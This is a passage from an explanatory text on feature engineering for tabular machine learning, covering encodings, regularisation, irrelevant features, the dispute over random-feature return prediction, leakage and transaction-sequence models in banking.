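- Weight of evidence, a form of target encoding long used in credit scoring. It replaces the category's default rate *p* by the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is the scale on which logistic regression adds things up.

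Leaving out the categories was clearly worst. For single decision trees, though, Matteucci and colleagues found that no encoding was significantly better than the rest. They call one-hot the best in their results section but weight of evidence the best in their conclusion.

The rankings also depended heavily on the set-up. Agreement between the rankings for decision trees and support vector machines was only 0.3, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even two studies of 25 datasets each could reach different conclusions, which helps explain why earlier, smaller comparisons had recommended different encodings.

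Pargent and colleagues compared encodings by training five kinds of model on 24 datasets. Each dataset had at least one categorical feature with more than ten values, and in one case 30,114. Their best method was target encoding with the data split into five parts and a statistical model setting the amount of shrinkage. It ranked first for every kind of model except support vector machines. On the two datasets with the most categories, target encoding without strong regularisation overfitted severely.

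Matteucci and colleagues note that the two results appear to conflict. One-hot encoding still did better for boosted trees in the subset of their results closest to the earlier study's settings, so the datasets are a likely explanation. Pargent and colleagues chose theirs for having many categories. They also allowed at most 125 one-hot columns per feature and combined the remaining categories. For the lasso, the highest limit they tried often worked best, which suggests that the limit held one-hot encoding back. One-hot encoding therefore seems a good default for features with few categories and many cases in each, while regularised target encoding seems to become more useful as the number of categories grows and the cases per category fall.

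Encoding still matters with newer models. In tests by Tschalzev and colleagues, TabPFN-2.5, a neural network trained in advance on large numbers of artificial tables, did not reliably learn the effects of categories with many values. The built-in category handling of LightGBM, another program for boosted trees, also missed them. TabM, a recent neural network, did well when such a category was important but could overfit when it was not. None of the models learned without help that a number may need to be read relative to its group. For example, an income of 2,100 euros may be high for one district and low for another. A column for the difference between a person's income and the district average supplies this information directly. Adding a package of such columns and new numerical features improved tree-based, linear and neural models on a standard set of benchmark tables, but the gain cannot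 be attributed to categorical encoding alone.

The choice of encoding often makes little difference to accuracy. In nine of their 24 datasets, Pargent and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the encodings, or even between encoding the many-valued columns and dropping them. *Interpretable vs Learned Encoders for High-Cardinality Fraud Detection* (2026) compares seven strategies on one set of card transactions, and their AUCs differ by only about 0.01. The best strategy, which used learned embeddings (lists of numbers that a network learns for each category), reached 0.9612. Sorting the categories into tiers that an auditor can read gave an AUC 0.0064 lower, a loss that may be worth accepting for a bank that must explain its model to a regulator. But the comparison did not include a test on transactions later than those used for training, so it cannot show which encoding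 performs best as fraud changes.

### Units, logarithms and bins

Encoding a number also requires decisions, starting with its unit. A nearest-neighbour model predicts a new case from the most similar past ones, and usually measures similarity as straight-line distance. Ana is 34 and earns 2,100 euros a month. Of two earlier borrowers, Dina is 35, earns 2,400 and repaid, while Emil is 60, earns 2,110 and defaulted.

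| Distance from Ana | Dina | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Income in euros | √(1² + 300²) = 300.0 | √(26² + 10²) = 27.9 |
| Income in thousands of euros | √(1² + 0.3²) = 1.04 | √(26² + 0.01²) = 26.0 |

In euros, Emil is Ana's nearest neighbour and the model predicts default. In thousands of euros, it is Dina, and the model predicts repayment.

The standard fix is *standardising*, which subtracts a column's average and divides by its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. If the standard deviations are 12 years for age and 600 euros for income, Dina is 0.51 away and Emil 2.17, whatever the original units. But this method assumes that 12 years of age count for as much as 600 euros of income. The distances also depend on who is in the table, since adding some very rich customers would make ordinary differences in income count for less.

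Units matter less for linear models and trees. When a feature changes from thousands of euros to euros, a linear model without a penalty changes its weight from −0.5 to −0.0005 and makes the same predictions, and a tree moves its cut from 2.5 to 2,500. Neural networks, however, can fail badly on raw numbers. *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning* (Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko, 2022) reports a dataset on which a plain network's typical error was 13.1 with raw inputs, 5.9 after standardising, and 5.7 with a transformation based on each value's rank.

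Taking the logarithm of income turns equal ratios into equal differences, so a rise from 1,000 to 2,000 euros counts as much as one from 2,000 to 4,000. The logarithm keeps the order of the values and can be reversed, so no information is lost. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so builders often add 1 to each income first. In a linear model, choosing between income and its logarithm is a claim about the world, because a weight on income in euros means that an extra 100 euros matters equally to the poor and the rich. A decision tree is almost unaffected, because every split on income has an equivalent split on its logarithm.

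Combining columns, however, can change what a tree learns. If default depends on debt divided by income, a tree working from separate columns has to approximate a slanted boundary with many small steps. Tschalzev and colleagues found that tree-based models did much worse than others on datasets known to contain such arithmetic patterns, and that even neural networks improved when given the ratio itself.

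*Binning* cuts a number into ranges and treats these as categories. If a lender puts incomes into bands of 1,000 euros, a linear model can give each band its own weight and so fit any pattern of ups and downs across the bands. However, 2,100 and 2,900 become identical, while 1,999 and 2,000 fall into different bands. Gorishniy and colleagues describe piecewise linear encoding, a version that avoids both problems. Each band has a column, which holds 1 if the value lies above the band, 0 if it lies below, and otherwise the fraction of the band that the value has covered. With four bands up to 4,000 euros, Ana's 2,100 becomes 1, 1, 0.1, 0 and 2,900 becomes 1, 1, 0.9, 0. A linear model on these columns can fit a line that bends at each boundary.

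### Neural networks, trees and the meaning of a column

Gorishniy and colleagues tested piecewise linear encoding on 11 datasets, most of them chosen because boosted trees had an advantage there. They also tested a *periodic* encoding, which multiplies a value by several numbers learned in training and takes the sine and cosine of each result. The periodic encoding, followed by a small extra layer, improved a plain network's average rank from 8.5 to 3.0, where 1 is best. The boosted-tree programs CatBoost and XGBoost averaged 3.6 and 4.6. The ranks varied so much between datasets that these averages show little about which of the three is best, but the improvement over the plain network is large. On California house prices, a piecewise linear encoding cut the network's error from 0.486 to 0.433, about the same as XGBoost's 0.434.

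XGBoost did not improve when Gorishniy and colleagues gave it periodic columns. Trees can split a column at any value, so these encodings mostly give the network an ability that trees already have.

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets. They tried about 400 settings for each model on each dataset and, in the main comparison, limited the training data to 10,000 rows. The tree-based models performed better throughout. Most of the gap remained on datasets with only numerical features, so categorical features were not the main cause.

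Three experiments showed what did matter. Smoothing the outcomes in the training data, so that similar rows had similar outcomes, reduced the trees' performance but barely affected the networks', which suggests that the networks had been failing to learn abrupt changes in the outcome. Adding columns of random numbers reduced the performance of plain networks more than that of trees. In the third, Grinsztajn and colleagues *rotated* the data, replacing the columns with weighted mixtures of them. After standardising, for example, age and income might become 0.8 × age + 0.6 × income and 0.8 × income − 0.6 × age. Anyone who knows the weights can undo the rotation, so no information is lost, yet the networks now beat the trees.

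Trees therefore benefit when someone has put age and income in separate columns. A plain network gains nothing from this because it mixes all its inputs in the first layer. Encoding each column separately before the mixing lets the network benefit too, and Grinsztajn and colleagues suspect that this is why several different numerical encodings all help.

In 2022, tree-based models outperformed the neural networks of that time. According to *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025), four recent network designs, including TabM, have numerical encodings of this kind built in. Gorishniy and colleagues used the same type of encoding for every column in a table, but thought this might not be the best choice. *From Uniform to Learned Knots* (2026) treats the encoding as a separate decision for each feature, because the same number can mean different things in different columns.

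### Clock time and blanks

If a column numbers the hours of the day from 0 to 23, the values for 23:00 and 01:00 differ by 22, although the times are two hours apart. The usual solution is to place the hour *h* on a circle with two columns, sin(2πh/24) and cos(2πh/24). The distance between 23:00 and 01:00 is then 0.52, the same as between 11:00 and 13:00, and midnight and noon are 2 apart. Both columns are necessary because 01:00 and 11:00 have the same sine.

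Encoding the hour as a sine and a cosine suits nearest-neighbour models and neural networks. A linear model can use the two columns to fit one smooth wave, with a single peak and a trough twelve hours later. That may be enough for the night-time blood tests in a hospital's records, but it cannot describe traffic on a road with a morning and an evening rush hour. One-hot columns for the hours would work better there. A decision tree can use the plain hour, though it needs an extra split for any period that crosses midnight.

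Missing values must also be encoded as numbers. Suppose a lender records the months since a person's last missed payment. Someone who has never missed one has no value to record, so many databases would store a special code such as 999. A linear model with a weight of −0.02 per month would subtract about 20 from that person's score, enough to make the predicted risk practically zero. Storing 0 instead would make the person look as if they had missed a payment this month. A decision tree can usually handle the 999, because one split separates it from the real values.

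A linear model needs an *indicator column*, which holds 1 where the value is absent and 0 elsewhere. The lender can then write 0 in the months column for people who have never missed a payment, and the indicator's weight separately adjusts the prediction for them. The indicator also records that the entry was blank, which may itself be informative, as when no doctor ordered a laboratory test. But a single indicator merges blanks that have different causes, such as those for people who have never missed a payment and those for people with no file at the credit bureau.

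Pargent and colleagues treated "missing" as an extra category in categorical features. Tschalzev and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that modern models handle missing values well enough. That finding concerns accuracy on data like the training data, and it may not hold if the meaning of a blank changes, as the meaning of a missing test result can between hospitals.

### Encoding a protected characteristic

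Encoding can change how much a model relies on a feature, even when the underlying information is the same. Kopp and colleagues made a dataset with two identical columns and encoded each differently. A small neural network then relied on the two columns to different degrees, measured by how far its predictions moved when a column's values were shuffled. Reliance also varied with encoding on five real datasets. They advise encoding all categories in a table the same way. The set-up deliberately exaggerates the effect by using only five hidden units and 50 training examples of each outcome, so the effect might be much smaller with a larger dataset.

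The choice of encoding matters most when the feature is something like ethnicity. In *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes*, Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues (2022) trained logistic regression, a neural network and boosted trees on data from COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They one-hot encoded ethnicity, target-encoded it or left it out. One of their measures of fairness was the gap between ethnic groups in the share of high-risk people that the model correctly identified. Including ethnicity improved accuracy and widened the gaps. One-hot encoding often gave about the same result as unregularised target encoding.

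Mougan and colleagues then regularised the target encoding by adding random noise to the encoded values during training. A moderate amount removed most of the unfairness and reduced accuracy only slightly. With a lot of noise, the results were often the same as without ethnicity. The best compromise for logistic regression was noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3, on values that run from 0 to 1, so a good part of the improvement in fairness probably comes from partly erasing the feature. As the noise increased, accuracy fell sharply for Asian and Native American defendants, who each made up less than 1 per cent of the data, but only slightly for African-American defendants, who made up 44 per cent. Shrinkage, the other method they tried, made almost no difference to boosted trees, which fits with a tree's ability to split two values however close they are.

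They separate two sources of unfairness. One is a real difference between the recorded outcomes of large groups, which more data will not remove. The other is chance in small groups, where a few cases determine the encoded value and more data would help. Combining ethnicity with marital status, a common trick for improving accuracy, produced 46 groups, many of them small. The largest gap between groups rose to 0.16, compared with 0.015 for ethnicity alone and 0.08 for marital status alone. The gap rose even when the model did not receive the combined column, so part of the rise must come from comparing more and smaller groups. Encoding the column widened the gap further, and regularisation brought it back down.

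The target in this study was COMPAS's risk rating, with medium and high combined, not whether people reoffended. The fairness figures therefore measure how evenly a model reproduces those ratings.

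## Including many features and letting the algorithm weight them

A lender that cannot decide whether to use income, its logarithm, or income relative to the district average can include all three as features. It can also add every other column it has and let the training procedure set the weights.

Including many features and letting the algorithm weight them is reasonable. Extra columns are easy to add, because banks and hospitals already store far more data than their models use. Theory often cannot show in advance which facts predict default or illness, and Samuel gave his checkers program so many features for the same reason. Someone who removes columns by hand may remove a useful one, whereas training can give a useless column a weight near zero. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) reports that few fields used more than 40 features in 1997,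 but that six years later researchers were working with tens of thousands. A typical study of gene activity had between 6,000 and 60,000 variables and fewer than 100 patients.

### How training selects

A linear model trained without a penalty gives almost every column some weight, because even a column of random numbers matches the outcomes slightly by chance. Regularisation makes weights costly. Training then minimises

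error on the training data + λ × penalty

where λ is a number the builder chooses. The *L1 penalty*, used by the lasso, is the sum of the sizes of the weights, |w₁| + |w₂| + … . The *L2 penalty*, used by a method called ridge regression, is the sum of their squares, w₁² + w₂² + … .

Suppose, for simplicity, that the features are standardised and uncorrelated, and that moving a weight *w* away from its best unpenalised value *a* adds (w − a)² to the error. Minimising (w − a)² + λ|w| moves the weight from *a* towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to exactly zero if *a* is within λ/2 of zero. Minimising (w − a)² + λw² divides the weight by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.4, three invented weights change as follows.

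| Feature | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Rents | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Prepaid phone | 0.10 | 0 | 0.07 |

Under L1, the first small step away from zero adds as much penalty as any later step of the same size. The phone feature does not reduce the error enough to offset that penalty, so its weight stays at zero. The first step adds almost no penalty under L2 (0.01² is 0.0001), so the feature keeps a small weight.

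Builders usually try several values of λ and keep the one that predicts best on rows held out of training. They need to standardise the columns first, because a penalty makes units matter even in a linear model. Income in euros needs a much smaller weight than income in thousands of euros, so it incurs a much smaller penalty.

An L1 penalty can remove most of the columns in a table. *Large scale L1 feature selection with Vowpal Wabbit*, a post on the practitioners' blog FastML, describes a contest to predict salaries from job adverts. The text and categories became about 240,000 columns, roughly as many as there were adverts. L1 cut the number about 40-fold, and a linear model seemed to work just as well on the remaining columns. However, Zou warns in *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net* that the lasso, which uses the L1 penalty, can do badly when features far outnumber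 cases or are highly correlated. The lasso can choose almost arbitrarily which of several correlated features keeps its weight.

A decision tree selects features by choosing which ones to split the data on. Suppose 20 of 100 borrowers defaulted. Predicting a 20 per cent chance of default for everybody gives a total squared error of 16. The training procedure tries every column and every possible cut. Splitting on more than one missed payment gives a group of 30 with 15 defaults and a group of 70 with 5, which reduces the error to 12.1. Splitting on renting gives two groups of 50, with 12 and 8 defaults, which reduces it only to 15.8. The tree therefore splits on missed payments and repeats the search within each group. A column that never gives the best split has no effect on the predictions.

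Computer scientists call this kind of search *greedy*, because it takes the best next step and never revisits an earlier one. Testing every possible set of features soon becomes impractical, since 40 features have more than a trillion subsets.

### Features that are useless alone

An obvious way to reduce the number of features is to compare each one with the target and drop those that show no relation to it. Guyon and Elisseeff built several small examples showing how this can discard useful information. The best-known follows the logical rule "one or the other, but not both", which can be illustrated with card fraud. Suppose a bank records whether a payment was made abroad and whether the customer's phone is abroad, and all four combinations are equally common.

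| Fraud rate (per cent) | Phone at home | Phone abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Card used at home | 1 | 9 |
| Card used abroad | 9 | 1 |

The fraud rate is 5 per cent for payments both at home and abroad, and it is also 5 per cent wherever the phone is. Each column looks useless alone, but together they separate payments with a 1 per cent risk from payments with a 9 per cent risk.

A column that is useless alone can also make another column more useful. An applicant's bank balance helps predict default, but it also depends on how long ago payday was. The number of days since payday is unrelated to default, but a model can use it to correct the balance. Columns that seem redundant can help too. If two columns measure the same thing with independent errors of equal size, averaging them reduces the error by a factor of √2, or about 30 per cent. Guyon and Elisseeff found that only perfectly correlated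 columns are truly redundant.

These examples are the best argument against pruning a table early, but keeping both columns does not guarantee that a model will use them. A linear model cannot represent the fraud pattern unless somebody adds a column for "card and phone in different places". A greedy tree may also miss it, because splitting first on either column does not reduce the error, and any other column will score better. Guyon and Elisseeff recommend adding products of features if the builder suspects such dependence, as many as the computer can handle. But 1,000 columns form 499,500 pairs, and each pair could match the outcome by chance. They accept that a builder with very few cases may have to rank columns one at a time, since that method is less prone to overfitting.

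### What irrelevant columns cost

Suppose the lender adds 1,000 columns of random numbers and tests each one against default at the usual 5 per cent level. A random column passes this test one time in 20, so about 50 will pass. If the table also contains ten features that really predict default, and all ten pass, five out of six of the columns that pass are noise. Testing all the pairs of noise columns would add about 25,000 more false positives. With 100 borrowers, the best of the 1,000 random columns will typically have a correlation of around 0.3 with default, which is stronger than that of many real features.

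A stricter threshold would remove most of the false discoveries, but also real features with weak effects. Guyon and Elisseeff suggest deciding when to stop adding features by using a "probe", an artificial noise column ranked alongside the data's own features. Once the next candidate looks no better than the probe, there is little reason to add it.

Penalised training has the same problem, because it can give weight to chance matches at the expense of real patterns. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, worked out how many training cases logistic regression needs as irrelevant features are added. He assumed that a few features, with weights of limited size, are enough to predict well. Under that assumption, the number of cases that is enough with an L1 penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of features. Going from 1,000 features to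 1,000,000 only doubles that logarithm.

Ng proved that with an L2 penalty, the number of cases needed can grow at least in proportion to the number of features, so the same change could require 1,000 times as many cases. This is a worst case, but the problem he used to prove it looks easy. The target is 1 whenever the first feature exceeds a threshold, and no other feature matters.

The reason is how rotating the data affects each penalty. Rotation, which Grinsztajn and colleagues later used in their experiments, replaces columns with weighted mixtures of them. It leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so L2 training does not favour a solution that uses one original column over one that uses a mixture of hundreds. The L1 penalty, like a decision tree, treats the original columns as special, which helps when only a few of them matter.

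Ng also ran simulations with 100 training cases, one relevant feature and up to 1,000 features in total. The error stayed low with L1 but quickly approached 50 per cent with L2, which is no better than tossing a coin. L1 also had the lower error when three features mattered, and when each feature mattered half as much as the one before. All these set-ups suit L1, because a few features hold nearly all the information. If thousands of features each held a little, setting most of their weights to zero would discard some of it.

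Irrelevant features harm nearest-neighbour models more, because each one adds a random amount to the distance between two people. Langley (1996), quoted on the web page *Feature selection*, observed that the number of cases such a model needs seems to grow exponentially with the number of irrelevant features. He found the same pattern in decision trees for some targets.

### More features than cases

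Traditional advice was to keep the number of features well below the number of cases. If the two numbers are equal, a linear model can usually fit the training data exactly in only one way. That fit may require very large weights, which produce erratic predictions for new cases. With more features than cases, many sets of weights fit exactly, and training can choose the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

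Suppose a training set has a single case, with a target of 1 and every feature equal to 1. A model with one feature needs a weight of 1. A model with ten features can give each a weight of 0.1, which fits equally well and reduces the sum of the squared weights from 1 to 0.1. Adding features allows smaller weights, which works like a hidden penalty on large weights.

Kelly's lecture slides, *The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), describe how predictions for new cases become extremely bad as the number of features approaches the number of cases, then improve again once features outnumber cases. Researchers call this pattern *double descent*. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) summarises theory in which the error can be lowest with many more features than cases and almost no explicit penalty. Laguerre adds that an exact fit is known to predict well only when the target has little noise.

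In the theory, extra columns help because they let the model approximate a pattern that a smaller model could not fit. This does not contradict Ng, whose extra columns contained no information. 양 (2025) makes the same distinction in *Virtue of Complexity*, slides from a seminar at Seoul National University, and warns that adding features unrelated to the target will not necessarily help.

### The dispute over 12,000 random features

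Stock returns are a hard test of this theory because they are mostly noise. Laguerre notes that predictors rarely explain more than 5 per cent of the variation in returns. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) nevertheless reported in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that models with more parameters than observations predict the US stock market better than simple ones.

"The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction" starts with 15 monthly predictors, including the ratio of dividends to prices, inflation and the previous month's return. To make a new feature, it multiplies each predictor by a random number, adds the products and takes the sine or cosine of the sum. Repeating this with new random numbers can turn the 15 predictors into as many as 12,000 features. The paper trains a linear model on only the previous 12 months, so with 12,000 features there are 1,000 for each month of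 training data. The model's forecast determines how much to invest in the market for the next month, and the paper repeats the procedure through data from 1926 to 2020.

Performance improved with more features. Kelly reports an annual Sharpe ratio (the average return above a safe investment, divided by its standard deviation) of 0.4 for the largest models. Most of that was a gain over simply holding the market. The gain had a *t*-statistic of 2.9, and values above about 2 are conventionally considered unlikely to be chance. In his slides, Kelly advises analysts to "use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features. He also works for the investment firm AQR, whose own paper on the subject, *Can Machines Time Markets* (Cao, Hecht and colleagues, 2024), has a section stating that the result does not justify data mining. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025)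 repeated the procedure with 600 features, on the assumption that adding more stops helping by 50 features per case.

In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) doubts that the model learned anything from its 12 months of data. Economists had assumed that a useful forecast would need decades of data, because most of the predictors change slowly and returns are very noisy. Nagel focuses on the most striking version, which has thousands of features and no explicit penalty.

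His argument begins with algebra. When features outnumber training months, the forecast is always a weighted average of the returns in those months. The weights depend on how similar the predictors in each past month are to the current ones. With thousands of these random features, the similarity of two months is approximately

exp(−2 × d²)

where *d* is the distance between their 15 original predictors. It is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, 0.14 at a distance of 1, and practically zero at a distance of 2. A further calculation adjusts the weights for the similarity of the training months to one another. The returns themselves play no part in setting the weights.

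Since the predictors change slowly, the most similar months are nearly always the most recent ones. The model therefore predicts that recent returns will continue, which makes it a form of the strategy known as *momentum*. When the predictors fluctuate more, all past months are less similar to the present, so the weights shrink and the strategy takes smaller positions. Nagel calls this volatility-timed momentum. It happened to do well in US market history, but the model would have followed it whether or not it worked.

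He tested this explanation in three ways. First, he wrote a simple rule that averages the last 12 returns, giving older returns steadily less weight, and divides the result by the predictors' recent volatility. The rule took positions similar to the large model's, performed about as well and accounted for most of the model's abnormal return. Second, he altered the returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses. The large model kept following a momentum strategy and lost money. Third, he removed most of the predictors' information about returns but preserved their slow movement and their volatile periods. The abnormal returns stayed nearly the same.

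Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, answered that such challenges "ultimately have little bearing" on the original theory or findings. In reply to Nagel, they made fake predictors with the same persistence and correlations with one another as the real ones, but no connection to real returns, and the predictive power disappeared. They consider it unsurprising that a model fails when someone changes only the returns. They also describe Nagel's simple rule as a "distillation", or short summary, of what the large model does.

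Both experiments with altered predictors could be correct, even though their results seem to contradict each other. Nagel kept the actual dates on which the predictors were volatile. If the fake predictors in the reply were volatile at other times, they would have lost the information about when to reduce the position. The real predictors would then contain useful information about market risk, even though the model had not learned from the 12 returns how to use it.

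The reply to the reversal test is less convincing. If the model had learned momentum from its training returns, it should have behaved differently when those returns showed the opposite pattern. Nagel also shows algebraically why it could not. He does not reject large models in general, and he accepts that with a very long training period, the same method could find months in decades of history that resembled the present and learn something from the returns that followed.

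Other economists questioned different parts of the study, and Bloomberg's report *AQR's Hard to Believe Study Spurs Clash* (2025) counted at least six critical papers. As Nagel recounts, Jonathan Berk objected that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 draws of the random numbers, so no investor could have earned them. Daniel Buncic averaged the forecasts across draws before measuring performance, and larger models no longer had an advantage. Kelly and Malamud replied that averaging many small models effectively creates a large one. Buncic also added a constant term, which the original model left out. According to 양, the defenders had omitted it to stop the model from learning momentum, and they report that a model with the constant behaves much like a momentum strategy.

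Elmore and Strauss (2025) found that forecasts from models with a large penalty had a correlation of 97.5 per cent with a plain average of the past 12 months' returns, and that adding features did not produce a profitable strategy. So with a large penalty or none, a simple rule based on recent returns reproduces most of the behaviour of a model with thousands of features.

Laguerre's results give some support to both sides. He compared models built from random features with a forecast of zero every month. These models cannot beat the zero forecast below a certain penalty, however strong the signal. With a larger penalty they often can, and the necessary penalty rises as the signal gets weaker. If the signal weakens between training and use, the damage grows with the number of features. Yet an investment strategy that set its penalty by his method did substantially better than one based on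 short-term reversals. This supports heavily penalised models with many features, but not the unpenalised version that Nagel criticised.

### Wide tables against a few columns

The largest direct comparison between using many features and using a few comes from social science. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reported the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a study that had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child and recorded 12,942 variables by the time the child was nine. For half of the families, 160 teams received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest.

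The organisers compared the entries with a simple regression on four variables. Three described the mother at the birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The best entries explained about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5 per cent for the other outcomes. They were only somewhat better than the four-variable benchmark. The errors depended more on the family than on the technique a team used.

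The other 12,938 variables may still have contained information. With about 2,100 training families, even a good method has trouble distinguishing many weak effects from chance, and a much larger study might have found more. But a welfare agency with a similar number of cases would have gained very little accuracy by asking thousands of extra questions.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, made a similar comparison with COMPAS, a program courts use to predict reoffending, using records of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS, which can draw on up to 137 facts about a person, was right in about 65 per cent of cases. A linear model with two features, age and number of previous convictions, was right in about 67 per cent. The company that sells COMPAS replied that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs, and that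 its risk score uses only six inputs. If so, the comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of using many features than the figure of 137 suggests, though it still shows that two public facts did as well as a commercial product.

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated the number of American doctor visits for flu-like illness from Google searches. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, explain that Google searched 50 million search terms for those that best fit 1,152 data points. With so many terms to choose from, some were certain to match by chance. Others matched because they were popular in winter, such as searches about high-school basketball, which the developers had to remove.

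The estimates missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which began outside the usual season. After changes to the model, they were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Official figures several weeks old gave better estimates of current flu levels. Changes to Google's search engine and in people's searches would have affected even well-chosen terms, so the noise columns were not the only problem. Lazer and colleagues also found that combining the search data with delayed official figures worked better than using either alone, so the searches did contain useful information.

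### Where many features help

Unlike researchers using the Fragile Families data, a large online advertising platform can learn from billions of adverts, and it finds out within minutes whether someone clicked. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes a Google system that handled billions of features, such as individual words in a search or advert. A rare word may be the best clue for the few searches that contain it, but in some models half of the features occurred only once in billions of training examples. The system left out many of the rarest features and used an L1 penalty to set other weights to exactly zero.

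When a model has many features, most of the benefit can come from a small share of them. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2014) measured how much each feature reduced the error in boosted trees. The top ten features accounted for about half of the total reduction, and the last 300 for less than 1 per cent. A fraction of a per cent can still be valuable to a company that sells billions of adverts. The same gain would mean little to a lender with 5,000 borrowers, which also has to keep supplying data for every feature for as long as it uses the model.

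Card fraud is similar, because thieves use stolen cards in many ways and a feature that reveals one method is useless against another. The amount of a payment reveals little by itself. More useful features include the amount relative to that customer's usual spending, the time since the last payment and the number of countries visited that day. Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and colleagues (2016), in *Feature engineering strategies for credit card fraud detection*, tested such features on data from a European card processor. Adding features for whether a payment came at an unusual time of day for that customer increased the money saved by 13 per cent on average. Somebody who understood fraud designed these features, so the result supports adding informative features more than it supports adding everything in the database.

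Text classification also works well with many features. In the document collections Guyon and Elisseeff describe, a model might use 15,000 word counts but have 5,000 to 800,000 documents to learn from.

### Columns that contain the answer

A table with many columns is more likely to include leakage. Target encoding can create it, as in the customer-number example, but a leaking column may also come straight from the database. Suppose the lender includes how many times its debt-collection department has called each customer. Past defaulters have many calls and good borrowers have none, so the column predicts default almost perfectly. A new applicant always has zero calls, because the department only phones people who have already stopped paying.

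Automatic selection makes this worse, since L1 penalties and greedy splits both favour the column that predicts best, and few features known before the outcome predict it as well as its recorded consequences do. Holding out test data does not help, because the test rows contain the same consequences. A builder can check when each entry was written if there are ten columns, but with 5,000, some of them overwritten every night, that check takes months and may never happen.

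Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected published reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. One example is a model that predicted which patients would develop high blood pressure, using features that included whether they were taking drugs for it. Doctors mostly prescribe these drugs after a diagnosis, so the model could in part be identifying patients who had already been diagnosed. The model would look highly accurate in a test but be least useful for patients whose condition nobody had noticed.

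Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined studies claiming that complex models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression did. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models had no substantial advantage. Leakage can therefore distort comparisons between methods as well as exaggerate a single model's accuracy.

Selecting features before setting the test data aside can leak the outcome even if every column is legitimate. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, simulated 50 cases in two equal classes, with 5,000 columns of pure noise. Using all 50 cases, they picked the 100 columns most correlated with the class. They then tested a nearest-neighbour model on cases held out of its training and measured an error of 3 per cent. The true error was 50 per cent, because the columns contained no information about the class. The test was not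 independent, because the held-out cases had helped to choose the columns. Unlike the scaling that Roth tested, this selection uses the outcome, once for each of the 5,000 columns. The remedy is to repeat the selection within each training set, without the test cases.

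## Models that build their own features

Even a table with thousands of columns contains only what somebody thought to calculate. A bank records individual payments, and its analysts turn them into columns such as average monthly spending. A *sequence model* takes the individual payments in order and learns during training which summaries of them help it predict.

Ana's row has two missed payments and no column for the reason. Her bank account shows a salary every month, then two months without one, then a salary from a new employer. A lender that is also her bank could train a model on such entries. The model might learn that payments missed during a gap in wages rarely lead to default, even though nobody had thought of a column for unpaid wages.

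### From payments to a prediction

*Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this kind at the Brazilian digital bank Nubank. The model works in five steps to predict whether a customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months later.

1. Split each payment into *tokens*, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. One token gives the direction of the payment (in or out), one of 21 gives the range its amount falls in, and three more give the month, day and weekday. The description, such as a shop's name, becomes several tokens for common fragments of words.
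2. Replace each token with its embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers in the larger version of the model. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them like any other weights.
3. Combine the embeddings in a *transformer*, the type of neural network used for language models. At each token, a layer calculates how relevant every earlier token is and adds a weighted mixture of their numbers to the token's own. After 24 layers, the list of numbers at the last token can reflect everything before it.
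4. Train the network to predict the next token in each customer's history. This requires no record of who defaulted, so every payment can serve as a training example.
5. Feed the list at the last token into a small network that outputs a probability of default, and train on the known outcomes.

Training can give two supermarkets similar embeddings if similar payments tend to precede and follow their names, even though nothing in the data labels them as supermarkets. Plain text would take about 55 tokens per payment, so a history of 2,048 tokens would hold only 37 payments. The special tokens for amounts and dates reduce each payment to about a quarter of that length.

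*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model at the British financial company Revolut, trained on 24 billion events from 26 million users. The events include app use and messages as well as payments. Training hides some of the tokens and adjusts the network until it can fill them in. Revolut then adapts the same network to credit scoring, fraud detection and four other tasks.

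### Why a single entry has no name

Suppose a customer's final embedding has two entries instead of 1,024. Ana's is (3, 4), Ben's is (1, 2), and the last layer has weights of 2 and 1, so Ana's score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Now rotate the embeddings by mixing the entries as follows:

new first entry = 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second

new second entry = 0.6 × second − 0.8 × first

Applying the same rule to the weights turns 2 and 1 into 2 and −1.

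| | Ana | Ben | Weights | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Rotated | 5, 0 | 2.2, 0.4 | 2, −1 | 10 | 4 |

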